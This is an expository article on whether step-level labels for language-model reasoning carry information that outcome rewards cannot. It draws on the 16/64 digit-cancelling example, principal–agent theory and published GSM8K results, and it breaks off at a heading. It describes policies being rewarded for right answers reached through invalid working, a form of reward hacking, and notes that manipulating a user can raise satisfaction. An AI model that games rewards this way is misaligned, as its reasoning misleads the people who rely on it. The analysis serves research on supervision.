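# Whether step labels carry information beyond what outcomes determine

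## How models are rewarded for answers and for steps

Outcome supervision and process supervision are two ways of giving feedback to a language model that solves problems in several steps. Outcome supervision gives feedback only on the final result, such as whether the answer to an arithmetic problem is correct. Process supervision gives feedback on each step. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) was the first comprehensive comparison of the two on a task posed in ordinary language. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI, 2023) repeated the comparison with harder problems and far more human feedback. Much of the vocabulary comes from these two papers.

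### A solution as a series of choices

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When given a problem, it can write out its working before the answer, with each step on its own line. Lightman and colleagues trained the model that generated their solutions to use this format because it made individual steps easy to identify.

A model asked to reduce 16/64 to lowest terms might divide both numbers by 16 and write 1/4. It might also strike out the 6 in each number and write 1/4. The second method is invalid because the 6 in 16 stands for six and the 6 in 64 for sixty, so the answer is right by accident. People miss this error too. In his foreword to Ekhad's *Automated Generation of Anomalous Cancellations* (2017), the mathematician Doron Zeilberger retells a story from the writer Haim Shapira, who cancelled the sixes in front of a class of engineering students.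 Nobody commented for more than a minute and a half, perhaps because the answer was correct.

A third possibility is to double both numbers and write 32/128. That step is correct, since the two fractions are equal, but it leads away from the answer.

Researchers call the model in training a policy, meaning a rule for choosing the next step. In Uesato and colleagues' formulation, the policy takes the problem statement and the steps so far and returns a next step. The rule involves chance. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* defines a policy as a function from each state to a probability distribution over actions. At 16/64, for example, a policy might divide with probability 0.7, strike out digits with probability 0.2 and double with probability 0.1.

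Reinforcement learning changes those probabilities. The policy acts and receives a number called the reward, and training makes the choices that led to a high reward more likely. Lambert illustrates this with a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random and, through trial and error, learns to switch it on when the room is cold. A language model usually receives one reward for the whole response.

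An outcome reward depends only on the final result. When a model simplifies 16/64, the reward is 1 if the last line reads 1/4 and 0 otherwise, and a short program can compute it without a human reader. Such rewards are now an established part of training reasoning models. According to Lambert, the recipe for the open model Tülu 3 ends with a small stage of outcome-reward training on about 10,000 prompts, and the recipe for DeepSeek R1 includes a large-scale stage.

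Training on 16/64 alone with an outcome reward would push the policy towards the invalid step of striking out the sixes. Suppose the policy gets one division in ten wrong. Dividing then earns an average reward of 0.9, while striking out the sixes earns 1 every time because it involves no arithmetic and leaves the correct answer, 1/4.

### Reward models and best-of-N

A program can check an answer only against an answer key, and a new problem may not have one. Developers therefore often train a second model, called a reward model, to score solutions.

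An outcome-trained reward model (ORM) learns from solutions whose final answers are marked right or wrong. Lightman and colleagues trained theirs to predict that mark after every token and used the prediction at the last token as the solution's score. A step-trained reward model (PRM, for process reward model) learns from marks on individual steps and gives each step a probability of being correct. Lightman and colleagues multiplied these probabilities to get the probability that every step is correct.

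If such a model assigns 0.05 to striking out the sixes and 0.99 to the final line, the solution scores about 0.05. The solution by division, whose steps are assigned 0.97 and 0.99, scores about 0.96. Both solutions end in 1/4, so an outcome-trained reward model learns from the same mark for each. The solution with the struck-out sixes is a false positive, meaning that its final answer is correct but at least one of its steps is invalid.

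A reward model can be used for best-of-N sampling, which draws N solutions to a problem and keeps the one the reward model scores highest, without changing the policy. Lightman and colleagues tested their reward models only in this way and left reinforcement learning of the policy to later work. They graded the chosen solution by its final answer, so a reward model that picks the solution with the struck-out sixes does as well on the test as one that picks the solution with the division. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues at Alibaba, 2025) found that policies do produce right answers from flawed working in practice, and that reward models that don't penalize such solutions get inflated best-of-N scores.

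The other main use of reward models is in reinforcement learning, where their scores serve as the reward. An outcome-trained reward model normally gives one reward at the end of the response. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) used a step-trained reward model to give a reward at the end of every step.

Both uses depend on the quality of the scores. A statistical review that shares its title with Lambert's book, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), warns that when the reward model is flawed, picking the top-scoring response can make reward hacking worse. It adds that a larger N may increase the risk by producing more outputs that exploit the flaw. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behaviour the designers did not want. A policy that learned to strike out digits because doing so earned reward would be a mild case.

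### Two things a step label can measure

A step label is a mark given to one intermediate step of a solution, or to one action when the model is an agent. Researchers have used the term for marks that measure two different quantities.

Validity is whether a step is correct or acceptable in itself, whatever happens afterwards. Success probability is the chance that a given solver, continuing from this step, reaches a correct result. An experimenter can estimate it with rollouts, a rollout being one sampled continuation from a partial solution to its end. If a model continues from 32/128 ten times and arrives at 1/4 in eight of them, the estimate is 0.8. (Lambert also uses "rollout" for a complete response to a prompt.)

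Two imaginary solvers that simplify fractions show how much the quantities can differ. The first divides the numerator and denominator by common factors, and gets the division right 90% of the time when both have two digits and 80% of the time when one has three. The second crosses out any digit that appears in both the numerator and the denominator.

| Step taken from 16/64 | Valid? | Success probability, dividing solver | Success probability, digit-striking solver |
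|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | n/a | 0.9 | 1 |
| Strike out the sixes, giving 1/4 | No | 1 | 1 |
| Divide both numbers by 16, giving 1/4 | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Double both numbers, giving 32/128 | Yes | 0.8 | 0 |

Striking out the sixes is invalid, but it raises the dividing solver's chance of a right answer from 0.9 to 1. Rewriting the fraction as 32/128 is valid but unhelpful, and it lowers that chance to 0.8. The digit-striking solver always fails from 32/128 because it strikes out the twos and gets 3/18. The success probability after this rewriting is therefore 0.8 or 0 depending on which solver continues, though the step is valid in both cases. Either solver is as likely to succeed after striking out the sixes as after dividing by 16, so those two steps differ only in validity.

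Zhang and colleagues distinguish process reward models, which evaluate whether the current step is correct, from value models, which estimate the prospect of reaching the correct answer later. Lambert likewise says the labels for process reward models mark whether a step is correct, which may differ from whether the model is on the right path. Wang and colleagues define the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the correct answer, which is success probability. Because they also call their model a process reward model, a method's name does not reliably indicate what its labels measure.

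Some step labels combine correctness and progress. Labelers for Lightman and colleagues could mark a step positive, neutral or negative, and their instructions reserved "positive" for correct steps that also made progress. Rewriting 16/64 as 32/128 would presumably have counted as neutral.

### Where step labels come from

Step labels have three main sources. People can read a solution and mark its steps, as Lightman and colleagues' labellers did. A language model can be prompted to check each step. Rollouts can supply the label from how often continuations sampled after the step end in the right answer, without a person or model checking the step itself.

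*A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which human step labels are the most faithful but the hardest to collect in quantity, while automatic methods scale well but introduce errors. The survey also lists formal verification tools, such as the proof assistant Isabelle, which can check a step exactly when the reasoning is in a formal language.

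The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (August 2026) still describes getting reliable step labels without exhaustive human marking as the central challenge for process reward models, and notes that estimates from rollouts remain tied to the final target. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (September 2026) adds that these estimates can diverge from the steps' intrinsic correctness.

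### What outcomes leave undetermined

A set of step labels may carry information that outcomes would not provide, however often they were observed. A label is recoverable if somebody could in principle compute it from outcomes alone, and independent if it records a judgement that outcomes do not determine.

Uesato and colleagues point out that a person who labels intermediate reasoning steps may be judging the steps directly or deferring to evaluations of the outcomes they lead to. If a student reduces 16/64 to 1/4 by striking out the sixes, a teacher who marks the step wrong because digits do not cancel is judging the step itself. A teacher who marks it right because 1/4 is in the answer book is giving outcome supervision, even though the label is attached to a step.

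*The Critical Horizon* (2026) formalizes the limits of outcome data. Under outcome supervision, the learner sees what happened at each step but not whether the step was correct. Any test of a step's validity can therefore rely only on differences between the outcomes that follow correct and incorrect steps. If both kinds of step lead to the same distribution of outcomes, more data does not help distinguish them.

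Checking more answers does not always expose an invalid step. Consider the proper fractions whose numerator and denominator each have two nonzero digits, and in which the numerator's last digit is the denominator's first. There are 360 of them, and striking out the shared digit gives the right value for four: 16/64, 19/95, 26/65 and 49/98. A policy that struck out digits everywhere would fail on the other 356, so outcome rewards over the whole set would soon train the habit out of it. But a policy that struck out digits on only those four and divided on the rest would never lose reward, however many of its answers were checked. Labeling the striking-out step invalid in any one of the four would penalize the policy.

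Whether step labels carry information beyond outcomes matters because researchers recommend process supervision on two separate grounds. Lightman and colleagues argue that it is a better training signal, since it locates the error in a failed solution, and that it is inherently safer, since it directly rewards reasoning that people endorse. The first claim can hold even if every label can be recovered from outcomes, because such labels may still help the model learn sooner which step to change. The second claim needs labels that withhold reward from something outcomes would have rewarded, and a label recovered from outcomes gives no ground for doing so. Success in mathematics is weak evidence for the second claim. Uesato and colleagues expect the two kinds of feedback to agree more closely there than elsewhere, because a bad step in mathematics usually spoils the answer, whereas manipulating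 a user may well raise the user's reported satisfaction.

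## When a step label can be worked out from outcomes

Whether a step label adds anything to outcomes depends on how it changes the ranking of the steps a policy could take. Reducing 16/64 to lowest terms is an example small enough to work out by hand.

### Four ways to begin

Suppose a weak solver can begin in four ways. It often makes mistakes with three-digit numbers, and it introduces an error into one in ten finished answers, for instance by copying 1/4 as 1/14. The success probabilities in the table are made up. The last two columns show each step's score, which is its success probability plus a weight w if the step is valid.

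| First step | Valid? | Success probability | Score if w = 0.1 | Score if w = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divide both numbers by 16, giving 1/4 | Yes | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Rewrite the fraction as 32/128 | Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| Strike out the sixes, giving 1/4 | No | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Subtract 10 from both numbers, giving 6/54 | No | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Subtracting 10 changes the value of the fraction, since 6/54 equals 1/9. The solver reaches 1/4 from there only if it discards this step and starts again.

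An outcome reward, averaged over many attempts, ranks the steps by success probability. Dividing and striking out the sixes tie for first, followed by rewriting and then subtracting. Ranked by validity, dividing and rewriting tie for first, while striking out and subtracting tie for last. If validity were the only reward, a policy would gain nothing by finishing and could keep doubling, to 64/256 and 128/512, until the program stopped it.

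The combined score is p + wv, where p is the success probability and v is 1 for a valid step and 0 for an invalid one. Any positive w breaks the tie between dividing and striking out in favour of dividing. Rewriting scores higher than striking out only when 0.2 + w > 0.9, which requires w > 0.7. Subtracting ranks last at every weight.

A policy that always takes the highest-scoring step loses at most the weight w in success probability, because validity can't add more than w to any score. In this example, a policy that can divide loses nothing, since dividing scores highest at every positive w. The threshold of 0.7 matters for a policy that has not learned to divide and has to choose between rewriting and striking out.

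### What a label can do to the ranking

Some labels speed up learning without changing the ranking by success probability. For example, if a label recorded the four success probabilities, the policy would learn the same preferences as it would from outcomes alone, but in fewer attempts.

Other labels distinguish between policies with equal outcomes. A policy that always divides and a policy that always strikes out the sixes both reach 1/4 in nine attempts out of ten, so checking more answers to this problem will never separate them. Giving any positive weight to the validity of the steps ranks the policy that divides higher.

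A label can also outweigh outcomes. With w at 0.8, a policy that cannot divide gets more reward for rewriting 16/64 as 32/128 than for striking out the sixes, even though it then gets the answer right two times in ten instead of nine. Labelling mistakes therefore do more harm when w is high. A wrong label can lower the policy's success probability by at most 0.1 when w is 0.1, but it can eliminate most of the right answers when w is 0.8.

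A label computed from success probabilities can speed up learning, but it cannot distinguish dividing from striking out. Both have a success probability of 0.9, so the formula gives them the same label. Designers therefore need an independent label to choose between equally successful policies. They also need one to overrule outcomes deliberately, though misusing a label computed from success probabilities can accidentally change how policies rank.

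### Taking the luck out of a result

A single result is a noisy measure of a step. Many reinforcement learning methods update a policy by making each chosen step more likely in proportion to a number, the step's credit. With an outcome reward, the credit for dividing is the result R, which is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 with probability 0.1. Its mean is 0.9 and its variance is

0.9 × (1 − 0.9)² + 0.1 × (0 − 0.9)² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09.

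If the credit is always 0.9 instead of R, this variance disappears. The expected update stays the same, because its direction depends only on the step taken and the average credit has not changed. The only remaining randomness is in which step the policy takes first. In practice nobody knows the mean exactly, but an average over ten fresh rollouts would estimate it with a variance of 0.009, a tenth of the original, and would require ten times as much sampling.

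The substitution leaves the expected update unchanged only if the mean is taken over rollouts from the policy being trained. Suppose the rollouts came from a stronger solver that gets from 32/128 to 1/4 with probability 0.95. Rewriting would then receive more credit than the 0.9 for dividing, although the policy being trained succeeds from 32/128 only one time in five. The labels would still come from outcomes, but those outcomes would be the stronger solver's.

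The mean must also replace the result as credit, not be added to it as extra reward. Suppose the success probability before the first step is 0.7. A line that only restates the problem leaves it at 0.7. If the training program added the success probability to the reward after every step, five such lines would raise the total reward by 3.5 without making a right answer any more likely.

Paying out changes in success probability avoids this. Write v₀ for the success probability before the first step, v₁ for the value after it, and so on up to the result R. The payments for a whole solution then add up to

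(v₁ − v₀) + (v₂ − v₁) + … + (R − vₙ₋₁) = R − v₀.

When the step rewards are added up, every intermediate value cancels, leaving the result minus v₀. Since v₀ is the same for every solution to the problem, the total rewards rank complete solutions exactly as the results do. A line that only restates earlier work receives no reward. The values may come from another solver, because a policy that gains 0.95 − v₀ by moving to 32/128 loses 0.95 later if it fails.

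In reinforcement learning, a step's advantage is the change in expected success that it brings. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (Jia, Rakhlin and Xie, 2025) proves the general result that using advantages as step rewards does not change which policy is best, whichever solver supplies the values. Using the success probabilities themselves as step rewards has no such guarantee. Jia and colleagues constructed a decision problem in which the policy that maximizes those rewards falls at least 1/3 short of the best policy, with total reward ranging from 0 to 1.

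*Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) shows that step labels that can be worked out from outcomes can bring a large practical gain in sampling, without any change to the policy. The method generates 40 partial solutions in parallel. At intervals, it draws a new batch from them, favouring those whose latest step raised the estimated probability of success, so that less computation goes into unpromising attempts. The estimate comes from a model trained only on whether solutions reached the right final answer.

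On 500 test problems from MATH, a benchmark of competition mathematics, the method solved 46.4% with one policy and 60.8% with another. An outcome-trained reward model that weighted votes among finished solutions reached 43.0% and 55.0%. Feng and colleagues trained both scoring models on the same data, so the improvement came from using outcome information earlier, not from having more of it. They also steered the batch by predicted validity, using a model trained on human step labels, but this did not help. 1/4 and 32/128 are equally valid, although 1/4 is the better form to continue from.

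### An employer who cares only about results

Economists studied a similar problem long before language models. A principal, such as an employer, hires an agent whose effort is hidden, and can base pay only on what both of them observe. Holmstrom (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, asked when a further signal about the agent's action allows a better contract than one based on the payoff alone.

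Let a be the action, x the payoff and y the signal. The signal is uninformative when the joint probability density of x and y splits into two factors,

f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a),

so that the action appears only alongside the payoff. Anyone who knows x then learns nothing more about a from y. Holmstrom proved that some contract using the signal makes both parties strictly better off exactly when the density does not split in this way. Even a very noisy signal passes the test if it costs nothing to obtain.

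His example is a repairman whose effort determines how long a machine is likely to run. The machine can also stop because of a component he doesn't control. If the employer can find out which component failed, the best contract pays the repairman more for the same running time when the failure was not his responsibility.

A step label on 16/64 is informative in this sense. Two workers may both hand in 1/4, and the label shows which of them struck out the sixes. But Holmstrom's principal cares only about wealth. He values effort because it raises the payoff, and he values the signal because it helps him get more effort at less cost. If dividing and striking out produce the same distribution of payoffs, he gains nothing by steering the worker from one to the other. The theorem therefore gives an employer who wants results a reason to look at the work, but no reason to prefer a valid method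 unless it raises the payoff.

The analogy with training has other limits. A contract that depends on luck exposes a risk-averse agent to risk, and a good signal reduces that exposure. Harris and Raviv (1979) found no gain from monitoring a risk-neutral agent, and a policy trained to maximize average reward is naturally described as risk-neutral. The nearest counterpart to the benefit in training is lower variance in the updates. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* adds that the result may fail when the first-order approach, a standard mathematical shortcut for describing the agent's choice, is invalid. The theorem also doesn't determine how much to pay for a signal. Holmstrom gives only an upper limit, the value of observing the action itself.

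### Three senses of "determined by outcomes"

The claim that outcomes determine a step label can mean several things, depending on which outcomes are observed. The employer sees one payoff for each piece of work, while an experimenter with a language model can go back to a partial solution and sample many endings.

Saying that a step label can be worked out from outcomes may mean that the result of the attempt fixes the label, so every step receives the same mark as the final answer. If the weak solver rewrites 16/64 as 32/128, that step counts as good when the attempt happens to end in 1/4 and as bad in the four attempts out of five that fail. In this sense, a person who finds the faulty line in a failed solution adds a great deal of information beyond the outcome, because the result alone does not locate the error.

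It may instead mean that, for a named solver, the distribution of results from this partial solution determines the label. The rewriting then has the value 0.2 regardless of how one attempt turned out. The solver has to be named because the value depends on it. Recoverable labels are those that enough rollouts would supply in this way, even if nobody has the budget to run them.

A looser claim is that a model with prior knowledge can learn the label from outcome data. An outcome-trained reward model might see digits struck out in hundreds of fractions, nearly always followed by a wrong answer, and learn to score that step low wherever it appears. It might then score it low even in 16/64, where striking out the sixes gives the right answer. It might also have read in textbooks, before this training, that digits do not cancel.

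In either case the low score matches a teacher's judgement, but the results for 16/64 did not determine it. The score comes either from a regularity across other problems, in which case it stays low only as long as the reward model doesn't learn the exceptions, or from a judgement of validity that people wrote down. A reward model trained on outcomes alone can therefore give scores that depend on more than outcomes.

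### Two axioms that make labels recoverable

Feng and colleagues observed that earlier papers on step labels had no formal definition of a correct step, and proposed one. They require every step, taken after the steps before it, to be either correct or incorrect, subject to two axioms:

- If every step of a solution is correct, its final answer is right.
- If any step of a solution is incorrect, its final answer is wrong.

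They use these to prove that a step is correct exactly when at least one solution with a right answer contains it after the same earlier steps.

Suppose a solution with a right answer contains the step. By the axiom about incorrect steps, an incorrect step would make the answer wrong. The answer is right, so the step is correct.

If the step and all the steps before it are correct, the solution can be finished using only correct steps. Every step of the finished solution is then correct, so its answer is right by the axiom about correct steps. The step therefore belongs to a solution with a right answer.

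The second direction needs two assumptions beyond the axioms. The first is that the earlier steps are correct, which Feng and colleagues ensure by counting everything after an incorrect step as incorrect. The second, which they do not state, is that any correct beginning can be finished correctly. This second assumption is harmless in arithmetic, because a solver with enough room can return to the original problem.

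Under these conditions outcomes determine every label. An experimenter samples endings, or rollouts, from each partial solution and marks the latest step correct if any ending is right. The solver must have some chance of producing a right ending where one exists, and the experimenter must sample enough rollouts to be likely to find one. From 32/128, where the weak solver succeeds one time in five, ten rollouts all fail with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11. If they all fail, the experimenter marks a valid step incorrect.

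The axioms also make perfect step labels redundant for grading finished solutions. If correct steps are labeled 1 and incorrect steps 0, the product of a solution's labels is 1 when its answer is right and 0 when it is wrong. Best-of-N with perfect step labels would therefore choose from the same solutions as best-of-N with an answer key.

Striking out the sixes breaks the axiom that an incorrect step implies a wrong answer, because the step is invalid but the solution still ends in 1/4. Subtracting 10 breaks the same axiom in the one case in twenty where the solver detects its mistake and starts again, since the finished solution contains an invalid step and a right answer. A test that looks for any successful ending would mark all four first steps correct. The example is consistent with the axiom that correct steps lead to a right answer. Researchers who checked the working behind right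 answers from real solvers have also found invalid steps.

Step labels can be worked out from outcomes if any step that leads to a right answer is defined as correct. Labels defined this way would no longer show whether a step is valid.

Jia and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a different assumption. In their model each step has a true reward, and the outcome is the sum of these rewards. A learner who sees only the sums can estimate a reward for each step by least squares, choosing the step rewards whose totals best match the observed ones. They proved that if the data cover the situations the new policy will meet, the amount of data needed to learn a good policy this way exceeds the amount needed with the step rewards themselves by at most a factor polynomial in the number of steps.

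This result does not cover the struck-out sixes either. Striking them out has a total of 1, the same as dividing, so the total does not include validity. If it did, the invalid solution would have a lower total, and whoever computed it would have had to read the working.

Even when outcomes determine a step label, recovering it can take too much data. *The Critical Horizon* assumes, like the two axioms, that a right result requires every step to be valid, and shows that an early step's signal in the result can fade exponentially with the number of steps after it. In its example of a 50-stage production line, each stage preserves 85% of the remaining signal, and tests on 10,000 finished wafers are enough to judge stages up to about 47 from the end. By the same formula, doubling the number of wafers adds only about four stages. Repeated rollouts from one starting point help little if their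 results are correlated. With a correlation of 0.1, any number of them provides no more information than ten independent ones. The polynomial bound of Jia and colleagues doesn't solve this problem, because the coverage it depends on can itself become exponentially poor in long processes. In such cases a person's step labels may be the only practical ones to obtain, although unlimited outcome data would determine everything they record.

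### Whether varied problems expose a bad method

One objection to the example of striking out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 is that this coincidence is rare. MathWorld's *Anomalous Cancellation* lists only four such proper fractions with two-digit numerators and denominators, so wrong answers on varied problems would soon expose the method.

The reply holds for a policy that uses one method for all fractions, but not for a policy that strikes out digits only when this gives the correct answer. How well varied problems protect against bad methods therefore depends on how policies generalize, which has to be tested by experiment.

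It also depends on which problems the designers choose. There are more exceptions among larger numbers, such as 106/265, which equals 10/25. Some exceptions form infinite families. For example, striking out the matching sixes in 166/664 leaves 1/4, which is the correct value, and the same is true of 1666/6664 and every longer fraction of this pattern. A training set of such fractions could be arbitrarily large without containing a problem on which the method fails.

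Training outcomes don't reveal the flaw in a method that succeeds on every training problem but would fail elsewhere. More varied problems are the right remedy in principle, but the designers have to think of the problems that would expose the method, or include them by luck. A person who reads the working can object to the method after one example.

Checking final answers on more varied problems does not rule out methods that succeed but that people object to. A student who copies 1/4 from the answer book gets 16/64 right, and will get every other fraction in the book right the same way. Adding fractions to the book only gives the student more answers to copy. The teacher can forbid copying or redefine the outcome to include the working, but either way somebody has to decide that copying is unacceptable, and that decision cannot be worked out from the marks for the final answers.

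## Grade-school word problems, where outcome training came close to step labels

Marks for final answers cannot distinguish a valid method from an invalid one that succeeds equally often. How much this matters in training depends on how often real models reach right answers through invalid working. Uesato and colleagues measured how often this happens in 2022, using GSM8K, a collection of grade-school arithmetic word problems, each with a whole-number answer and a worked solution written by a person. They trained a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on 7,118 problems and tested it on another 1,319.

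Uesato and colleagues started some policies from the plain language model with five worked examples in its prompt, and these had no other human solutions to learn from. Other policies first learned to reproduce the human solutions to the training problems. The researchers class this imitation as process supervision, since the policy learns every step from a person. It requires much more human writing than supplying final answers does, because a solution is hundreds of tokens long and a final answer is one to four.

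Most of the policies then went through rounds of reinforcement learning. A policy wrote 96 solutions to each training problem, a filter selected from them, and the policy learned to imitate the selection. One filter kept solutions with the right final answer. Another kept the solution that an outcome-trained reward model scored highest. A third built a solution step by step, using a step-trained reward model to choose the best of 96 candidates at each step.

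At test time, a policy again wrote 96 solutions. The system chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by each solution's reward-model score. After a weighted vote, it returned the highest-scoring solution with the winning answer.

The researchers counted trace errors as well as wrong final answers. Among solutions that reach the right answer, the trace error rate is the share with at least one incorrect step. They left out solutions with wrong answers because an answer key already catches those.

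### What the annotators marked

Annotators saw the problem, the human solution and the model's solution, and marked the model's first major mistake. Their instructions defined this as "a step where the information expressed is incorrect", or one after which "it would no longer be possible to reach the correct solution" without undoing the step.

The definition combines two tests. The first is whether the information is incorrect, which concerns validity. The second is whether the correct solution is still within reach. This is closer to success probability, because it concerns what can follow the step, but it does not depend on a particular solver. It resembles the criterion of Feng and colleagues, under which a step is correct if some solution with a right answer contains it.

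A step can be a mistake because it states something false or because the solver has to abandon it to succeed, and either fault can occur alone. A solution that begins "we should add the two numbers" when the problem calls for multiplication states no false fact, but the solver has to abandon that plan to succeed. Striking out the sixes in 16/64 is invalid, though it gives the correct answer, 1/4. Because false information is enough to make a step a mistake, step labels can record a judgement that outcomes do not determine.

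Every step before the first major mistake was labeled "correct", and that step and all later ones were labeled "incorrect". A label therefore describes all the working up to that point, so a sound calculation after a major mistake is still labeled incorrect. After discarding about a fifth of the data for quality reasons, the researchers had 9,856 step labels on 1,560 solutions to 530 problems. To make the most of their budget, they had chosen only problems that the policy trained on human solutions got wrong by majority vote.

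### Agreement with labels the reward model never saw

Uesato and colleagues' outcome-trained reward model learned to predict, after each step, whether the solution's final answer would be right. On a separate set of 162 solutions with 913 steps, its predictions agreed with the annotators' step labels on 85% of steps and with the outcome labels on only 77%, although it had trained on outcome labels alone.

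Part of this gap could arise even if the reward model can't detect whether a step is valid. Suppose a five-step solution goes wrong at the fourth step. The annotators label the first three steps correct, while the outcome label is "incorrect" for all five. When the reward model scores the first step, its input doesn't include the later error, so it will predict success, which matches the annotators' label.

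The comparison is cleaner at the last step, where the reward model has the whole solution as input and the two kinds of label differ only for false positives. The model's predictions still agreed more with the annotators' labels, so it must have rejected more than half of the false positives in the set, even though an answer key would accept them all. There were probably few such solutions.

Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognizing correct steps is simpler for a reward model than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's answer. This is the loosest sense in which outcomes can determine a label. The outcome data showed which solutions succeeded, and a model already trained on a lot of arithmetic could use its knowledge of correct steps to predict success.

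Selection among finished solutions supports the same conclusion. For the policy that imitated human solutions, replacing the majority vote with the outcome-trained reward model cut trace error from 11.4% to 4.4%. Trace error covers only solutions with right answers, which all get the same outcome label, so the reward model evidently selected solutions with better reasoning.

The researchers caution that this result may be specific to the domain. It may depend on how hard the answer is to compute without the working, and on how rarely incorrect steps lead to a correct answer in mathematics.

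Later evidence suggests that wrong steps in solutions with right answers are rare mainly in easy mathematics. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts checked solutions by twelve open models. Among solutions with right answers, they found errors in 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on the competition problems of MATH, and 32.2% and 51.8% on two harder collections, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The experts counted missing justifications as errors, which may explain part of the rise.

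Stronger models also produce false positives. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) reports rates from 13.8% for GPT-5-thinking to 48% for o4-mini. These were measured on 32 questions selected because every right answer a baseline model gave to them relied on flawed working, so they are weak evidence of the rates in ordinary use.

### What rewarding final answers left behind

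The table gives Uesato and colleagues' main results. "Outcome model" and "step model" stand for the outcome-trained and step-trained reward models.

| Starting point | Filter in reinforcement learning | Choice at the test | Wrong final answers | Trace error (range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five examples | Right answer | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7) |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0) |
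| Five examples | Right answer | Outcome model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) |
| Five examples | Outcome model | Outcome model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | Outcome model | 14.8% | 4.4% (0.6–8.3) |
| Human solutions | No reinforcement learning | Step model | 14.1% | 3.5% (0.5–6.5) |
| Human solutions | Right answer | Outcome model | 14.2% | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) |
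| Human solutions | Outcome model | Outcome model | 12.7% | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) |
| Human solutions | Step model | Step model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

With majority voting, the policy trained on final answers got almost as many answers right as the policy trained to imitate human solutions, with a final-answer error of 23.5% against 22.3%. But its trace error was much higher, at 19.8% against 11.4%, and a developer who checked only the answers would have missed this.

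When the outcome-trained reward model selected among solutions from the policy trained on final answers, trace error fell to 12.4%. It fell to 5.5% when a reward model of that kind also filtered the training solutions. Neither system used human step labels, and the five examples were the only human-written working either was given. Unlike the answer key, the outcome-trained reward model could score one solution with the right answer above another.

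The ranges make some of these comparisons less certain. Two annotators read each of 200 right-answer solutions per system. The low end of a range counts only errors that both marked, the high end counts errors that either marked, and the main figure is the average across annotators. The difference between 19.8% and 11.4% has the same direction under all three counts. The fall from 12.4% to 5.5% comes from errors that only one annotator marked, since errors that both marked rose from 2.1% to 2.6%, or about one solution in 200.

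The annotators agreed on 87% of these solutions, but most of the solutions were sound, so the annotators would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34. On the training data, where the task was to find the first incorrect step, kappa was 0.915. Uesato and colleagues attribute the difference to how subtle mistakes are in solutions that reach the correct answer. They printed five randomly chosen trace errors and disagreed with one of the annotations, which penalized a solution for a blank line.

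Different starting points also complicate the comparison, because the step-trained policy behind the 3.8% began by imitating human solutions, whereas the policies behind the 12.4% and 5.5% began with five examples. In Uesato and colleagues' table, training on final answers reached 3.7% trace error when the policy had first imitated human solutions and the outcome-trained reward model selected its solutions at test time. This contradicts their statement that every system trained directly on final answers had high trace error, 12.4% at best. Among the policies that began with human solutions, all three training filters ended between 3.4% and 3.8%.

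The human step labels therefore added little that this experiment could detect. In the most direct comparison, both reward models chose among solutions from the same policy. Trace error was 4.4% with the outcome-trained model and 3.5% with the step-trained one, and the ranges overlapped heavily. Because they had so few step labels, Uesato and colleagues started the step-trained model from the outcome-trained model's parameters and fine-tuned it on the 1,560 annotated solutions. The outcome-trained model had learned from 96 solutions to each training problem, or roughly 680,000 in total. More step labels might have made a larger difference.

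### A right answer from "2 days in a day"

In one test problem, a man changes his face mask twice every time he goes out. He goes out three times a day, and the question is how many masks he uses every two days. A policy trained on final answers from the five-example start calculated 3 × 2 = 6 masks a day. It then wrote that he "goes out 6 face masks every day", that "there are 2 days in a day", and that 6 × 2 = 12.

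The answer, 12, is right, so the outcome reward is 1. The line about two days in a day is still a major mistake under the annotators' definition because the information is false. The researchers picked this example because it was bad. Its error differs from striking out the sixes in 16/64, since multiplying six masks by two days is correct and only the reason given for it is nonsense.

More varied problems would not necessarily expose this habit, because a policy that wrote "there are 5 days in a day" and multiplied by five would also get the five-day version right. Such a solution misleads a pupil who reads it to learn the method, which is why Uesato and colleagues give education as a case where the steps matter in themselves.

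A program that compared the intermediate results, 6 and 12, with those in a worked solution would not catch the error either. Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026), in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, used this kind of check to train a much smaller model, with 0.5 billion parameters, on GSM8K, rewarding each step whose calculation matched one in the reference solution. The model then answered 63.7% of the test problems correctly, against 53.8% for the model rewarded only for final answers. In a sample of 45 problems, however, its working was valid in only 22% of cases, against 40% for the other model. The abstract states the opposite, and the sample is small, but the figures show that rewarding each step does not necessarily make the steps valid.

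Uesato and colleagues' policies with poorer reasoning did not do noticeably worse on unfamiliar problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, which they had not trained on, the systems had error rates of 63% to 68%, with no clear pattern by type of supervision. Better reasoning may have helped when a system could decline to answer. Withholding the 30% of answers with the lowest reward-model scores cut errors to about a fifth for systems that had imitated human solutions, and to about a third for the policy trained on final answers from five examples. The researchers suggest that valid steps give the reward model a better basis for confidence, but say that this needs further investigation.

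### Why answer rewards do not remove the errors

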